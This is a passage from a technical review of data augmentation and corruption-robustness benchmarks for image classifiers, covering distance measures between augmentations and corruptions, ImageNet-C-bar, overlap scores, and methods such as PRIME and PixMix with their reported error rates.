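$$d_{\text{MSD}}=\min_{t\in\mathbb{A}}\big\|f(t)-\bar f_c\big\|$$

They drew 100,000 augmentations for the sample and averaged each corruption over 100 random versions.

For example, suppose each image has only two features, with impulse noise at (4, 0) and motion blur at (0, 3). If an augmentation applies each corruption to half of the images, its average is (2, 1.5), and its MMD to impulse noise is 2.5. If only 10% of the images get impulse noise and the rest get motion blur, the average moves to (0.4, 2.7), and the MMD grows to 4.5. The MSD is close to zero in both cases because the sample contains some images with impulse noise.

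Mintun and colleagues trained networks on mixtures of impulse noise and motion blur and tested them on impulse noise. As the share of impulse noise in training fell, the MMD rose linearly, but the error and the MSD both stayed low until the share was almost zero.

### Why a few similar images are enough

Their explanation is that networks can memorize rare examples. With AugMix, a network sees about 5 million different altered images during training on CIFAR-10. Even if only 1% of them resembled a certain corruption, that would be 50,000 examples.

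A further experiment tested this on AugMix itself, without its consistency loss. Mintun and colleagues drew 100,000 of its random edits and ranked them by their distance to the CIFAR-10-C corruptions, giving each of the 75 combinations of corruption and severity an equal share of the closest ones. They then trained networks on small, fixed subsets of these edits:

- About 1,000 edits chosen at random worked as well as the usual 5 million.
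- About 100 of the closest edits worked slightly better than full AugMix, with an error about 1 point lower.
- Choosing the most distant edits cost about 5 points of accuracy.

Edits were chosen by their closeness to the test corruptions only to test the explanation. Training a competing model this way would break the benchmark's rule. Having no similar edits lowered performance about five times as much as using similar edits all the time raised it. A method can therefore spread its training images over many kinds of edit, because a small share of each kind is enough.

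The experiment also gives stronger evidence than a correlation would, because every network trained on edits from the same nine operations. But the most distant edits may differ from the closest in other ways, such as by distorting the picture more, which could also raise the error.

### The test on 512 augmentation schemes

Mintun and colleagues next checked how well the MSD predicts error. They trained a network with each of the 512 (2⁹) possible subsets of AugMix's nine operations, combining the operations in chains and mixtures as AugMix does, and measured its error on the 15 corruptions of CIFAR-10-C. For each corruption, they computed the rank correlation between MSD and error, which is 1 if subsets with smaller distances always have lower errors and about 0 if the two rankings are unrelated.

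| Group | Rank correlation between MSD and error |
|---|---|
| Noise | Gaussian 0.76, shot 0.83, impulse 0.90 |
| Blur | Defocus 0.83, glass 0.69, motion 0.86, zoom 0.77 |
| Weather | Snow 0.65, frost 0.66, fog 0.68, brightness 0.27 |
| Digital | Contrast 0.66, elastic 0.77, pixelate 0.35, JPEG 0.33 |

The correlation was above 0.6 for 12 of the 15 corruptions. The MMD generally correlated poorly with error, as expected, because an augmentation scheme with many operations has an average far from any single corruption, even though some of its edits are close to several of them.

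The correlation alone doesn't show that similarity lowers the error. Schemes with more operations tend to have a smaller MSD to every corruption, but they also give the network more varied training images, which could help for some other reason. Mintun and colleagues partly addressed this by looking at single operations. Solarizing can scatter bright spots over a picture, rather like impulse noise. Schemes that included it had a much smaller MSD to impulse noise but about the same MSD to motion blur. Including sideways translation reduced the MSD to motion blur but left the MSD to impulse noise about the same. The MSD therefore depended on which operations a scheme included, not only on how many.

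In another check, they took an ordinarily trained network and adjusted only the means and variances in its normalization layers to fit the augmented images. Its error still correlated with the MSD, though less strongly. This fits Mummadi and colleagues' finding that ordinary networks already contain robust features but give them too little weight.

The measure worked badly for brightness, pixelation and JPEG compression. Mintun and colleagues suggest that their features may not represent brightness well because it is a single property that varies a lot between ordinary pictures. The schemes' errors on brightness also differed by only a point or two, so there was little variation to predict. Taking the features from a VGG network instead of the Wide ResNet gave similar results for most corruptions, but the measure still worked badly for these three.

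They also placed three published methods on the same charts. Patch Gaussian was close to the noise corruptions and to glass blur, which randomly swaps neighbouring pixels and so looks partly like noise. AutoAugment was close to contrast and defocus blur, as expected, because they had kept its contrast and sharpness operations for this comparison. Fog was an exception because AutoAugment's distance to it did not predict its error there, even though distance and error on fog had a correlation of 0.68 across the 512 schemes.

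*PRIME* later made a similar comparison on ImageNet, using features from a different network. For each of 1,000 images, it measured how far a corrupted copy was from the closest of 100 augmented copies. The median distance, in thousandths, was 6.43 for the unaltered image, 3.55 for AugMix's chains alone, 2.61 when AugMix also mixed them, and 1.61 for PRIME's own images. However, AugMix's images resembled the blurs more closely than PRIME's did, and PRIME without a consistency loss was also weaker than AugMix on blurs. *Robustness and invariance properties of image classifiers* (2022) concludes that mixing makes images that look like the corruptions, and that AugMix's basic operations do not get close enough by themselves. That would help explain why random AutoAugment, which used the same operations without mixing, gained so little on motion blur.

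### ImageNet-C-bar

If AugMix and Patch Gaussian do well on ImageNet-C because their training images resemble its corruptions, they should gain less on corruptions that look different. To test this, Mintun and colleagues made ImageNet-C-bar (its name is written with a bar over the C) and a small-image version, CIFAR-10-C-bar. They chose the corruptions as follows:

1. Adapt 30 new corruptions from image filters and noise generators available online, each at ten severities that people can still interpret. They include warps, blurs, colour changes, noises and edits that cover part of the picture.
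2. Assemble 100,000 candidate test sets of ten corruptions at five severities each. Keep only sets on which an ordinary network's average error is within 1% of its error on ImageNet-C.
3. Measure how far each candidate set is from ImageNet-C.
4. Rank the 30 corruptions by how much they add to this distance on average, and keep the top ten.

Step 3 compares corruptions with corruptions, so it uses the MMD. For a candidate set *N* and the set *I* of ImageNet-C corruptions, both including their severities, the distance is

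$$d(N,I)=\mathbb{E}_{c\in N}\Big[\min_{c'\in I}d_{\text{MMD}}(c,c')\Big]$$

Because the procedure takes the minimum distance, a new corruption has to be far from every old one, not just from their average. Step 2 matches the error because stronger distortions usually lie further away. Without this matching, the procedure would tend to pick the hardest corruptions rather than the most dissimilar ones.

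Mintun and colleagues fixed the selection procedure before looking at the augmentation methods' results, and the network that supplied the features had trained with only flips and crops. They therefore did not pick corruptions on which AugMix or the other methods happened to fail. But they picked the ten most unusual corruptions out of 30, so ImageNet-C-bar is a harder test of transfer than ten random new corruptions would be.

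The ten chosen corruptions are three kinds of smooth, cloud-like noise (brown, Perlin and plasma), two wave patterns, a checkerboard that hides parts of the picture, light sparkles, dark sparkles, a distortion like that of light passing through rippling water, and "blue noise sample", which scatters dark pixels over the image. Cameras are unlikely to produce the checkerboard corruption. The set is useful mainly because nobody had designed a method with these corruptions in mind.

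### How much of each gain remained

The table gives average corruption errors for ResNet-50, in percent, not mCE. The test images lack the extra JPEG compression of the released ImageNet-C files. The last three columns, calculated from these errors, show each method's improvement over ordinary training on each benchmark, in percentage points, and the second improvement as a share of the first.

| Training | ImageNet-C error | ImageNet-C-bar error | Gain, ImageNet-C | Gain, ImageNet-C-bar | Share kept (%) |
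|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 58.1 | 57.7 | | | |
| Patch Gaussian | 49.3 | 56.6 | 8.8 | 1.1 | 13 |
| Style transfer | 52.4 | 55.8 | 5.7 | 1.9 | 33 |
| ANT | 48.8 | 53.9 | 9.3 | 3.8 | 41 |
| DeepAugment and AugMix | 41.0 | 48.3 | 17.1 | 9.4 | 55 |
| DeepAugment | 46.6 | 51.0 | 11.5 | 6.7 | 58 |
| AugMix | 49.2 | 52.4 | 8.9 | 5.3 | 60 |
| AutoAugment | 55.0 | 55.7 | 3.1 | 2.0 | 65 |

Every method gained less on ImageNet-C-bar than on ImageNet-C. On ImageNet-C, AugMix and Patch Gaussian were practically tied, and ANT was slightly ahead of both. On ImageNet-C-bar, AugMix was 1.5 points better than ANT and 4.2 better than Patch Gaussian, which no one could have predicted from their ImageNet-C errors.

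The two noise methods kept less of their gains than the methods with more varied edits. The differences among the last four rows are too small to mean much. AutoAugment's gains are so small that a change of half a point on ImageNet-C-bar would move its share by 16 percentage points. The scores for ANT, DeepAugment and the combination of DeepAugment and AugMix each come from a single network that the original researchers released. Those networks were trained with somewhat different settings, which could explain part of their gain over the ordinary network. Mintun and colleagues trained the others five times each, though the style transfer network started from one already trained on ImageNet.

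The order was the same on CIFAR-10-C-bar, with ten training runs per network. The ordinary network's error was 27.0% on the old corruptions and 27.1% on the new ones. On the new corruptions, Patch Gaussian kept 3.3 points of its 10.0-point reduction in error (33%), AugMix 11.1 of 15.9 (70%), and AutoAugment 6.1 of 7.6 (80%). The MSD also predicted the errors on many of the new corruptions, but it did poorly on some, such as inverse sparkles.

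The ordinary ResNet-50 did equally well on the two benchmarks, but ImageNet-C-bar could still be harder for good networks in general. To check this, Mintun and colleagues tested five networks whose robustness comes mainly from something other than augmentation.

| Network | ImageNet-C error | ImageNet-C-bar error | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| EfficientNet-B0 | 55.7 | 53.4 | −2.3 |
| EfficientNet-B0 with Noisy Student | 52.1 | 52.2 | +0.1 |
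| Small vision transformer | 44.5 | 41.1 | −3.4 |
| ResNeSt-50 | 44.4 | 41.6 | −2.8 |
| ResNeXt-101, weakly supervised | 38.1 | 39.2 | +1.1 |

Three of the five made fewer errors on the new corruptions, and the largest increase was 1.1 points, compared with 3.2 to 7.3 points for every augmentation method except AutoAugment. ImageNet-C-bar is therefore not harder in general. The first two rows share an architecture, and comparing them suggests that Noisy Student is not a clean control. It lowered the error by 3.6 points on ImageNet-C but by only 1.2 points on ImageNet-C-bar, or 33% as much. Mintun and colleagues describe Noisy Student as combining augmentation with a new training procedure, so it may have lost part of its gain for the same reason as the other augmentation methods.

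### Gains on a few corruptions

Averages hide how uneven the results were. The next table shows the error rates on each corruption for some of the methods.

| Corruption | Ordinary | AugMix | Patch Gaussian | ANT | DeepAugment | DeepAugment and AugMix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blue noise sample | 68.6 | 43.2 | 60.3 | 35.8 | 41.7 | 34.9 |
| Single-frequency wave | 79.0 | 67.4 | 76.7 | 63.7 | 50.9 | 48.0 |
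| Concentric sine waves | 84.7 | 76.3 | 82.1 | 76.4 | 74.6 | 69.7 |
| Plasma noise | 71.7 | 72.2 | 74.1 | 75.5 | 73.3 | 67.9 |
| Checkerboard | 49.4 | 46.1 | 48.5 | 56.9 | 53.9 | 49.8 |
| Brown noise | 37.5 | 38.8 | 38.9 | 41.0 | 37.2 | 35.2 |
| Perlin noise | 34.3 | 32.4 | 34.6 | 35.2 | 30.3 | 30.6 |
| Sparkles | 32.4 | 32.3 | 32.1 | 35.0 | 32.9 | 32.9 |
| Inverse sparkles | 76.7 | 76.4 | 76.5 | 76.1 | 74.7 | 74.3 |
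| Caustic refraction | 42.8 | 39.2 | 42.1 | 43.3 | 40.9 | 39.8 |

All the methods reduced error on blue noise sample, most of them by a lot. This corruption arguably should not be in the set. Mintun and colleagues note that it is conceptually similar to impulse noise, and that their measure may have placed it far away only because impulse noise adds bright pixels and this one adds dark ones. Without blue noise sample, the gains on ImageNet-C-bar shrink to 0.3 points for Patch Gaussian and about 0.6 each for ANT, style transfer and AutoAugment. AugMix still gains 3.0 points, DeepAugment 4.4, and the two together 6.7. On CIFAR-10-C-bar, all of Patch Gaussian's average gain came from blue noise sample, where its error fell from 42.9% to 9.0%. On the other nine corruptions it did slightly worse than ordinary training.

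Much of the rest comes from the two wave patterns. On the seven corruptions in the lower part of the table, DeepAugment with AugMix lowered the average error by only 2.0 points, AugMix alone by 1.1, and DeepAugment alone by 0.2, while ANT raised it by 2.6. These averages exaggerate the weakness because they leave out the three corruptions with the largest gains. Still, AugMix and DeepAugment each lowered the error on all 15 corruptions in ImageNet-C, but each did worse than ordinary training on at least two of the ten in ImageNet-C-bar.

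The drop between the benchmarks may also partly reflect their different mixes of frequencies. Yin and colleagues had found that training on noise protects against high-frequency disturbances but can do harm at low frequencies. ANT's results fit this finding well, with large gains on the dark specks and regular waves and losses on the three cloud-like noises. Mintun and colleagues accept that a corruption's frequencies can affect error independently of its similarity to the augmentations. They suggest this may be why style transfer lost so much of its gain, since it mainly alters texture and ImageNet-C-bar has fewer high-frequency corruptions than ImageNet-C.

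### Another way to measure overlap

Laugros and two co-authors approached the same problem from the side of the benchmark. Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2021), in *Using the Overlapping Score to Improve Corruption Benchmarks*, did not compare how corruptions look. They trained one network on each corruption and checked how much this helped with the others. Let $R^m_c$ be the accuracy of network *m* under corruption *c* divided by its clean accuracy. For two corruptions $c_1$ and $c_2$, with $m_1$ and $m_2$ the networks trained on each and *s* an ordinary network, the overlapping score is

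$$O_{c_1,c_2}=\max\left\{0,\ \frac12\left(\frac{R^{m_1}_{c_2}-R^{s}_{c_2}}{R^{m_2}_{c_2}-R^{s}_{c_2}}+\frac{R^{m_2}_{c_1}-R^{s}_{c_1}}{R^{m_1}_{c_1}-R^{s}_{c_1}}\right)\right\}$$

If training on defocus blur helped with motion blur half as much as training on motion blur itself, and the fraction in the other direction were a third, the score would be about 0.42. This method is slower than computing features because it requires training a new network for each corruption, but it doesn't depend on anyone's judgment of visual similarity.

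The noises, blurs, pixelation and JPEG compression overlapped considerably. Laugros and colleagues concluded that ImageNet-C is unbalanced, because protection against one of these corruptions improves the score on many others. They then looked for new corruptions with an overlap score of zero with all 15 ImageNet-C corruptions and found two. "Border" paints a single-shade frame around the picture, and "obstruction" covers a random square. The table shows corruption errors for ResNet-50s relative to AlexNet (lower is better). Its first group consists of the noises, blurs and pixelation.

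| Training | Eight overlapping corruptions | Other seven | Border | Obstruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 81 | 73 | 53 | 63 |
| Style transfer | 71 | 68 | 56 | 69 |
| AugMix | 66 | 65 | 50 | 63 |
| ANT | 60 | 68 | 58 | 71 |
| DeepAugment | 59 | 63 | 60 | 72 |

All four methods gained more on the overlapping corruptions than on the rest of ImageNet-C. On the two new corruptions, border and obstruction, style transfer, ANT and DeepAugment were worse than ordinary training by 3 to 9 points. DeepAugment was the best of the four on ImageNet-C but the worst on both new corruptions. It had also done badly on the checkerboard corruption in ImageNet-C-bar, which likewise hides parts of the image, so the method seems to handle partly covered objects poorly.

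AugMix improved results on the border corruption by 3 points and left those on the obstruction corruption unchanged. Rotating or shifting a picture leaves empty strips at its edges, so AugMix's training images may contain something like a border. AutoAugment lowered the error on the checkerboard corruption from 49.4% to 43.8%, and Mintun and colleagues suggest the same reason.

### Whether this was training on the test distribution

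The answer depends on how closely an augmentation matches the corruption it is tested on. The examples below run from the closest match to the most distant.

| Overlap | Training images | Test corruption |
|---|---|---|
| Identical edit | AutoAugment's contrast operation | Contrast |
| Same family | Patches of Gaussian noise at other strengths | Gaussian, shot and impulse noise |
| Look-alike | Overlaid, shifted copies in AugMix | Motion blur |
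| Dissimilar | Any of the methods | Plasma noise, sparkles |

Using an augmentation identical to a test corruption is training on the test by any definition, and researchers already remove such augmentations or disclose them. The published version of AugMix contains none, but PyTorch's default version includes some.

The rule allows training on edits from the same family as the test corruptions, which amounts to much the same thing as training on the corruptions themselves. Patch Gaussian kept only an eighth of its ImageNet-C gain when tested on ImageNet-C-bar, and most of that came from a corruption that also scatters specks over the image. Its ImageNet-C score largely measured how well it had learned to handle noise. ANT kept a larger share of its gain, but nearly all of it disappears when the "blue noise sample" corruption is excluded. Saying that these two methods trained on the test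 distribution is mostly fair as a description of their scores, but it is unfair to the researchers, who reported results without the noise corruptions.

Augmentations that only resemble a test corruption are harder to judge than identical ones. AugMix was not designed to imitate motion blur, but its training images contain a rough version of it, which is probably one reason its gain on motion blur was among its largest. Mintun and colleagues argue that similar augmentations deserve the same care as identical ones. But if augmentation works by bringing some training images close to the test images, banning every similar augmentation would exclude every one that works. AugMix will still help users whose photographs have motion blur, whatever the reason for the gain. However, it would be a mistake to use the size of that gain to predict how much AugMix will help with corruptions that no training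 image resembled.

AugMix and DeepAugment kept more than half of their ImageNet-C gains on ImageNet-C-bar, so those gains did not come only from overlap with ImageNet-C. But their ImageNet-C scores overstated how well they protect against unfamiliar corruptions. It is also unclear how closely DeepAugment's training images resemble either set of corruptions, because Mintun and colleagues measured its error but not its MSD.

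### The case for held-out corruptions

Mintun and colleagues compare corruption robustness to an ordinary learning problem in which the augmentations are the training set, the corruptions are the test set, and the task is to keep the same prediction however the image is altered. Both sets are tiny in this comparison, since ImageNet-C has 15 corruptions and several methods use only about ten basic operations. With so few examples, standard practice would be to tune a method on one set of corruptions and test it once on another.

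The four validation corruptions that Hendrycks and Dietterich supplied are poorly suited to be a held-out set because, as Mintun and colleagues point out, they resemble the test corruptions. Speckle noise and Gaussian blur, for example, have close relatives in ImageNet-C, so tuning a method on them also tunes it for the test. A held-out set needs different kinds of corruption, but it can use the same ImageNet photographs.

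ImageNet-C-bar was a held-out set for every method in the tables above, since it did not exist when researchers designed them. If a team uses it to choose among versions of its method, it becomes a second validation set. A single held-out set is also only a small sample of possible corruptions. Mintun and colleagues found that, without the blue noise sample and checkerboard corruptions, AutoAugment and Patch Gaussian had errors of 57.3% and 57.2%, against 57.4% for ordinary training, so whether these methods seemed to help depended on including those two corruptions.

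Their measure could in principle reveal such problems before a test, but it has limits. It does not reflect AugMix's consistency loss, which changes how a network learns from the images rather than the images themselves. They say it also does not cover more complex image changes such as style transfer. The correlations come from CIFAR-10, and the misplaced blue noise shows that two edits can be far apart in the features yet affect a network in much the same way. A small MSD is therefore a good reason to suspect that a gain will not transfer, but a large one does not guarantee that a test is independent.

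The study also explains why augmentation helps as much as it does. Training on a simple edit can protect against many complex edits that resemble it, and adding dissimilar edits does little harm. A method that covers many kinds of edit is more likely to include one that resembles an unforeseen corruption. This is consistent with the better results of the broader methods on ImageNet-C-bar.

### The disagreement of 2020

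Mintun and colleagues also propose that Hendrycks and colleagues and Taori and colleagues disagreed about natural shifts because they used different test sets. Gains on edited images should carry over only to real images that look similar to the edited ones. Mintun and colleagues did not test this explanation, but it is consistent with the results on real blurry photographs and on ImageNetV2, whose images do not resemble any particular corruption.

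The MSD is harder to apply to renditions because it compares an edited image with its original, and a rendition such as a tattoo of a goldfish has no original photograph to subtract. AugMix may have helped with renditions because its images look like them. This is plausible for posterized pictures and cartoons, but without a measurement it explains the result only after the fact.

A second paper from the Grenoble group, *Using Synthetic Corruptions to Measure Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts* (Laugros, Caplier and Ospici, 2021), offers some indirect support. It sorted 40 corruptions into six categories by their overlapping scores. Five of the categories have a recognizable theme: spatial changes, blurs, lighting, fine-grained artefacts and colour distortions. Across 21 networks, the accuracy losses from two corruptions had an average correlation of 0.67 if the corruptions came from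 the same category and 0.10 if they came from different ones. Robustness to one kind of corruption is thus a poor predictor of robustness to another, even when both are artificial.

Laugros and colleagues then built thousands of small benchmarks at random and compared them with natural test sets. The average correlation with the accuracy lost on ImageNet-R was 0.635 for benchmarks with six corruptions from only two categories, and 0.678 for those with one corruption from each of the six categories. On ImageNetV2, the correlation rose from 0.691 to 0.751. Drawing corruptions from more categories therefore made the benchmarks a slightly better guide to natural shifts.

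These correlations are much higher than the 0.24 that Taori and colleagues reported for ImageNetV2, but the two studies measured different things. Laugros and colleagues used the plain drop in accuracy, which tends to be smaller for networks with higher ordinary accuracy, and Taori and colleagues removed that effect. A benchmark can therefore be good for identifying which of two networks performs better under a natural shift and still reveal little about whether an augmentation method has made a network more robust than its ordinary accuracy would predict.

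## Augmentation methods tested on held-out corruptions, 2021–2026

ImageNet-C-bar, released in 2021, let researchers test whether a new augmentation method's gains extended beyond the 15 corruptions in ImageNet-C. Most methods that followed AugMix also alter several copies of an image and blend them. They differ in the alterations, in what else they blend in, or in how they choose the blend. Not every team tested on ImageNet-C-bar, and it is a weaker test for some newer methods because their augmentations resemble its corruptions.

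### PRIME

AugMix relies on nine hand-picked operations. *PRIME* replaces them with three broad families of random transformations, each with one setting for strength and one for smoothness. Within those limits, it uses the distribution with the highest entropy, which favours no transformation more than those limits require. It does this by drawing the coefficients of every transformation from a normal distribution.

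The first family consists of filters. A filter adds to each pixel a random weighted sum of the pixels in the 3 by 3 square around it, which can sharpen or soften edges and change the contrast. The second family consists of warps, which move each point of the image by a random amount. With the position $(r_1,r_2)$ running from 0 to 1 in both directions, the displacement is

$$\tau'(r)=\sum_{i^2+j^2\le K^2}\beta_{i,j}\sin(\pi i r_1)\sin(\pi j r_2)$$

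The coefficients β shrink for the finer waves, so the warp stays smooth, and the displacement is zero at the borders. The third family changes colours. It replaces each colour value *x*, on a scale from 0 to 1, with

$$\gamma(x)=x+\sum_{n}\beta_n\sin(\pi n x)$$

Black and white stay the same, but values in between can change a lot. With a single term, *n* = 50 and β = 0.05, the nearly identical greys 0.49, 0.50 and 0.51 become 0.54, 0.50 and 0.46, so a smooth surface such as a wall comes out grainy. On ImageNet, PRIME uses 20 consecutive values of *n* at a time, from a range up to 500.

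The full method works as follows:

1. Make three copies of the photograph.
2. Put each copy through three steps. At each step, apply a filter, a warp, a colour change or nothing, with equal probability and at a random strength.
3. Draw four random weights that add up to 1, with every way of dividing the total equally likely.
4. Average the three altered copies and the original photograph with these weights.

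The original image has an average weight of a quarter in PRIME's mix, compared with a half in AugMix. PRIME's maximum distortion strengths were chosen by eye to be as high as possible while keeping the subject recognizable.

The table gives their results as error rates in percent, except for the last column, which gives mCE. ImageNet-100 is a 100-class subset of ImageNet, and ImageNet-100-C is its corrupted version.

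| Training | Clean error, ImageNet-100 | ImageNet-100-C | Clean error, ImageNet | ImageNet-C (mCE) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 12.0 | 50.3 | 23.9 | 76.7 |
| AugMix | 11.3 | 39.3 | 22.5 | 65.3 |
| DeepAugment | 13.7 | 32.3 | 23.3 | 60.4 |
| PRIME | 14.1 | 28.4 | 23.0 | 57.5 |
| DeepAugment and AugMix | 13.5 | 26.9 | 24.2 | 53.6 |
| DeepAugment and PRIME | 15.1 | 25.1 | 24.5 | 51.3 |

The ImageNet-100 columns are the fairer comparison, because one team trained all those networks in the same way. For the full ImageNet, the team took the AugMix and DeepAugment networks from a public collection, while the PRIME network had 100 further passes through the data after ordinary training. On ImageNet-100, PRIME's error on corrupted images was 3.9 points lower than DeepAugment's. Without the consistency loss taken from AugMix, PRIME's error was 31.2%, only 1.1 points lower than DeepAugment's.

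PRIME adds no noise to its training images. The PRIME paper says that most corruption benchmarks disallow this, although Hendrycks and Dietterich's rule permits uniform noise. Even so, protection against noise accounts for the largest part of PRIME's improvement. The next table shows percent accuracy on ImageNet-100-C for networks trained with one family of transformations at a time, without the consistency loss.

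| Transformations | Noise | Blur | Weather | Digital | All 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.3 | 48.6 | 54.8 | 62.6 | 49.7 |
| Filters | 60.7 | 55.4 | 66.6 | 72.9 | 64.1 |
| Warps | 30.1 | 56.2 | 57.6 | 65.4 | 53.8 |
| Colour changes | 67.4 | 52.6 | 54.4 | 67.1 | 59.9 |
| All three | 78.8 | 58.3 | 66.0 | 74.8 | 68.8 |

The colour changes alone raised accuracy on noise by 40 points. PRIME's designers attribute this to mixing colour-changed copies with the original, which produces images that look like noisy ones. The three noise corruptions account for more than half of PRIME's overall gain of 19 points. The gain on the other twelve is still large, averaging about 11 points.

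PRIME uses no operation that shares a name with a test corruption, but it produces close imitations of several. The paper attributes PRIME's success to this resemblance. It also cites Mintun and colleagues' finding that earlier methods did worse on corruptions unlike their augmentations, but its main results cover only the standard 15 corruptions, so they can't show how much of PRIME's advantage would remain on dissimilar ones.

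PRIME adds little training time. On ImageNet-100, training with it took 1.27 times as long as ordinary training, compared with 1.20 times for AugMix. Saving four altered copies of each photograph in advance worked nearly as well as making new ones during training, with an accuracy of 67.2% compared with 68.8%.

### PixMix

PRIME and AugMix blend a photograph only with altered versions of itself. In *PixMix*, Hendrycks, Zou and colleagues (2021) add other pictures. They downloaded 14,230 fractals, intricate computer-made patterns that repeat at different scales, from collections on the art site DeviantArt. They also used 4,700 feature visualizations, images computed to produce the strongest possible response in one part of a trained network. They argued that structured pictures would be more useful in training than random noise, which makes an image less predictable but adds no structure.

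For each photograph, PixMix works as follows:

1. Start with the photograph or, with a probability of one half, with a copy altered by one random operation such as rotating, solarizing or posterizing.
2. Draw a number of rounds from 0 to 4, all equally likely.
3. In each round, pick a second image *z*. With equal probability, this is a newly altered copy of the photograph or a random picture from the collection.
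4. Combine *z* with the current image *x*, either by addition or by multiplication. Addition gives $w_1x+w_2z$, and multiplication gives roughly $x^{w_1}z^{w_2}$. Draw the two weights separately from a Beta distribution, so that they need not add up to 1.
5. Keep the photograph's label, since a fractal doesn't belong to any of the classes.

With these settings, about 61% of the training images contain at least one fractal or feature visualization, and 10% are unaltered photographs.

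Hendrycks and colleagues tested PixMix on ImageNet-C and ImageNet-C-bar. They reported mCE for ImageNet-C and a plain error rate for ImageNet-C-bar, so the table also gives an approximate average error for ImageNet-C, calculated from the individual corruption errors and AlexNet's error rates. All networks are ResNet-50s, and AugMix was trained without its consistency loss.

| Training | Clean error (%) | ImageNet-C (mCE) | ImageNet-C error (%) | ImageNet-C-bar error (%) | Gain, ImageNet-C | Gain, ImageNet-C-bar |
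|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 23.9 | 78.2 | 61.9 | 61.0 | | |
| AutoAugment | 22.4 | 73.8 | 58.3 | 58.0 | 3.6 | 3.0 |
| AugMix | 22.8 | 71.0 | 56.1 | 56.5 | 5.8 | 4.5 |
| Style transfer | 25.4 | 70.9 | 55.9 | 57.6 | 6.0 | 3.4 |
| Mixup | 22.7 | 72.7 | 57.4 | 55.0 | 4.5 | 6.0 |
| PixMix | 22.6 | 65.8 | 51.5 | 44.3 | 10.4 | 16.7 |

Every augmentation method that Mintun and colleagues tested gained less on ImageNet-C-bar than on ImageNet-C. PixMix, by contrast, gained more than 1.5 times as much on ImageNet-C-bar as on ImageNet-C. Taken at face value, this is the best transfer to held-out corruptions of any method so far.

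Results on the individual corruptions suggest that PixMix may have gained partly because its training images resemble some of the test images. About 60% of the gain came from three of the ten corruptions: plasma noise, where error fell from 77% to 48%, concentric sine waves (86% to 48%) and single-frequency waves (80% to 47%). All three lay a regular or cloud-like pattern over the photograph, as PixMix does. Feature visualizations from the early layers of a network, the kind that PixMix uses, often consist of stripes and simple repeating textures. ImageNet-C-bar differs from ImageNet-C, but its construction does not prevent later augmentation methods from resembling its corruptions.

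Mixup's results support this interpretation. Mixup overlays a second photograph on the first, and it was the only other method in the table to gain more on ImageNet-C-bar than on ImageNet-C. However, nobody has measured the distance between PixMix's images and these corruptions, so the resemblance is still a guess.

When the three patterns and blue noise sample are excluded, PixMix lowered the average error on the remaining six corruptions by 7.3 points and AugMix by 3.5, so resemblance to the patterns doesn't fully explain the results. On ImageNet-C, PixMix's lead over AugMix came mostly from the three noise corruptions. Without them, the average corruption error was 69.3 for PixMix and 71.4 for AugMix, and PixMix was slightly worse on blur.

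On small images, PixMix behaved more like the earlier methods. It lowered the error of a Wide ResNet from 26.4% to 9.5% on CIFAR-10-C and from 26.4% to 13.6% on CIFAR-10-C-bar, so its gain on the second benchmark was about three quarters of its gain on the first. With AugMix, the errors were 12.4% and 16.4%, respectively. Clean error was 4.2% with PixMix and 4.4% without it.

The fractals and feature visualizations used in PixMix contributed less than the paper's emphasis on them suggests. On CIFAR-100-C, the ordinary network had an error of 50.0%. PixMix reduced it to 34.1% by mixing only altered copies of the photograph, and to 30.5% with the full collection of pictures. Replacing that collection with ordinary photographs from the internet gave 34.5%, no better than using no outside pictures. The fractals and feature visualizations therefore have some particular value, but they account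 for only 3.6 of the 19.5 points gained.

On renditions, PixMix lowered ImageNet-R error from 63.8% to 60.1%. Style transfer did better, at 58.5%, but raised clean error by 1.5 points.

Hendrycks and colleagues put methods that train on noise in a separate table, because such augmentations "sometimes nearly overlap with the test distribution". In that table, ANT has a lower mCE than the ordinary network, 67.0 against 78.2, but both have an error of 61.0% on ImageNet-C-bar. If these figures are right, none of ANT's gain carried over to ImageNet-C-bar. A copying error is possible, because the table also gives 61.0% as ANT's error on ImageNet-R, and the entries for speckle noise repeat in the same way. Mintun and colleagues had found a gain of 3.8 points for ANT.

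### Hardest mixtures, feature noise and Fourier waves

Three other methods each change a single step of AugMix or of the methods related to it.

*AugMax* (2021) keeps AugMix's chains and operations but searches for the mixing weights that give the network's predictions the highest loss, instead of choosing them at random, and trains the network on that mixture. This applies the idea behind adversarial training to blends of ordinary edits, such as rotation and posterization, instead of invisible perturbations. The search adds computation, and *PRIME* describes the method as too complex to be practical for large-scale tasks. Because AugMax uses the same operations as AugMix, its images can resemble the test corruptions in the same way.

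*NoisyMix* (Erichson, Lim and colleagues, 2022) adds noise to both the image and the features, the numbers that pass between the network's layers. It combines this with Mixup, AugMix and the consistency loss. The image noise belongs to the same family as three of ImageNet-C's corruptions. Feature noise is harder to classify because it doesn't correspond to any particular edit of the image.

Vaish, Wang and Strisciuglio (2024), in *Fourier-Basis Functions to Bridge Augmentation Gap*, add Fourier waves to the training images. These are regular stripe patterns like the ones Yin and colleagues used to map a network's sensitivity. One of the ten corruptions in ImageNet-C-bar, the usual held-out set, also consists of such stripes, though none in ImageNet-C does. That corruption nearly copies a training edit, so the method's average score on ImageNet-C-bar needs the same scrutiny as Patch Gaussian's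 score on ImageNet-C.

### Stylized synthetic images

All these methods start from the photographs in the training set, but image generators can now supply new images. In *Stylized synthetic augmentation further improves Corruption Robustness*, Siedel, Regmi and colleagues (2025) combined generated images with style transfer and tested the result on both kinds of corruption.

Their images come from a diffusion model, a network that has learned to turn random noise into a picture step by step. It can produce pictures of a chosen class, so each one arrives with a label. Siedel and colleagues used a published collection of a million such images. The method has three parts:

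1. In each pass through the data, replace about half of the real training images with randomly chosen synthetic ones, so that the total number stays the same.
2. Repaint some of the images in the style of one of 1,000 paintings, using AdaIN, the technique behind Stylized-ImageNet. Real images get the full style, and synthetic ones a random strength between 10% and 100%.
3. Apply TrivialAugment, which picks one operation at random from AutoAugment's set and applies it at a random strength.

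The second step assumes that synthetic images have good shapes but slightly unnatural textures, which repainting replaces. On CIFAR-100, repainting half of the synthetic images raised their Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) from 3.3 to 13.1. FID is a standard measure that compares the features of two sets of images, and the increase means the synthetic images resembled real ones much less. But accuracy and robustness were highest when 40 to 50% of the synthetic images were repainted. A generator's FID is therefore a poor guide to how useful its images are for training.

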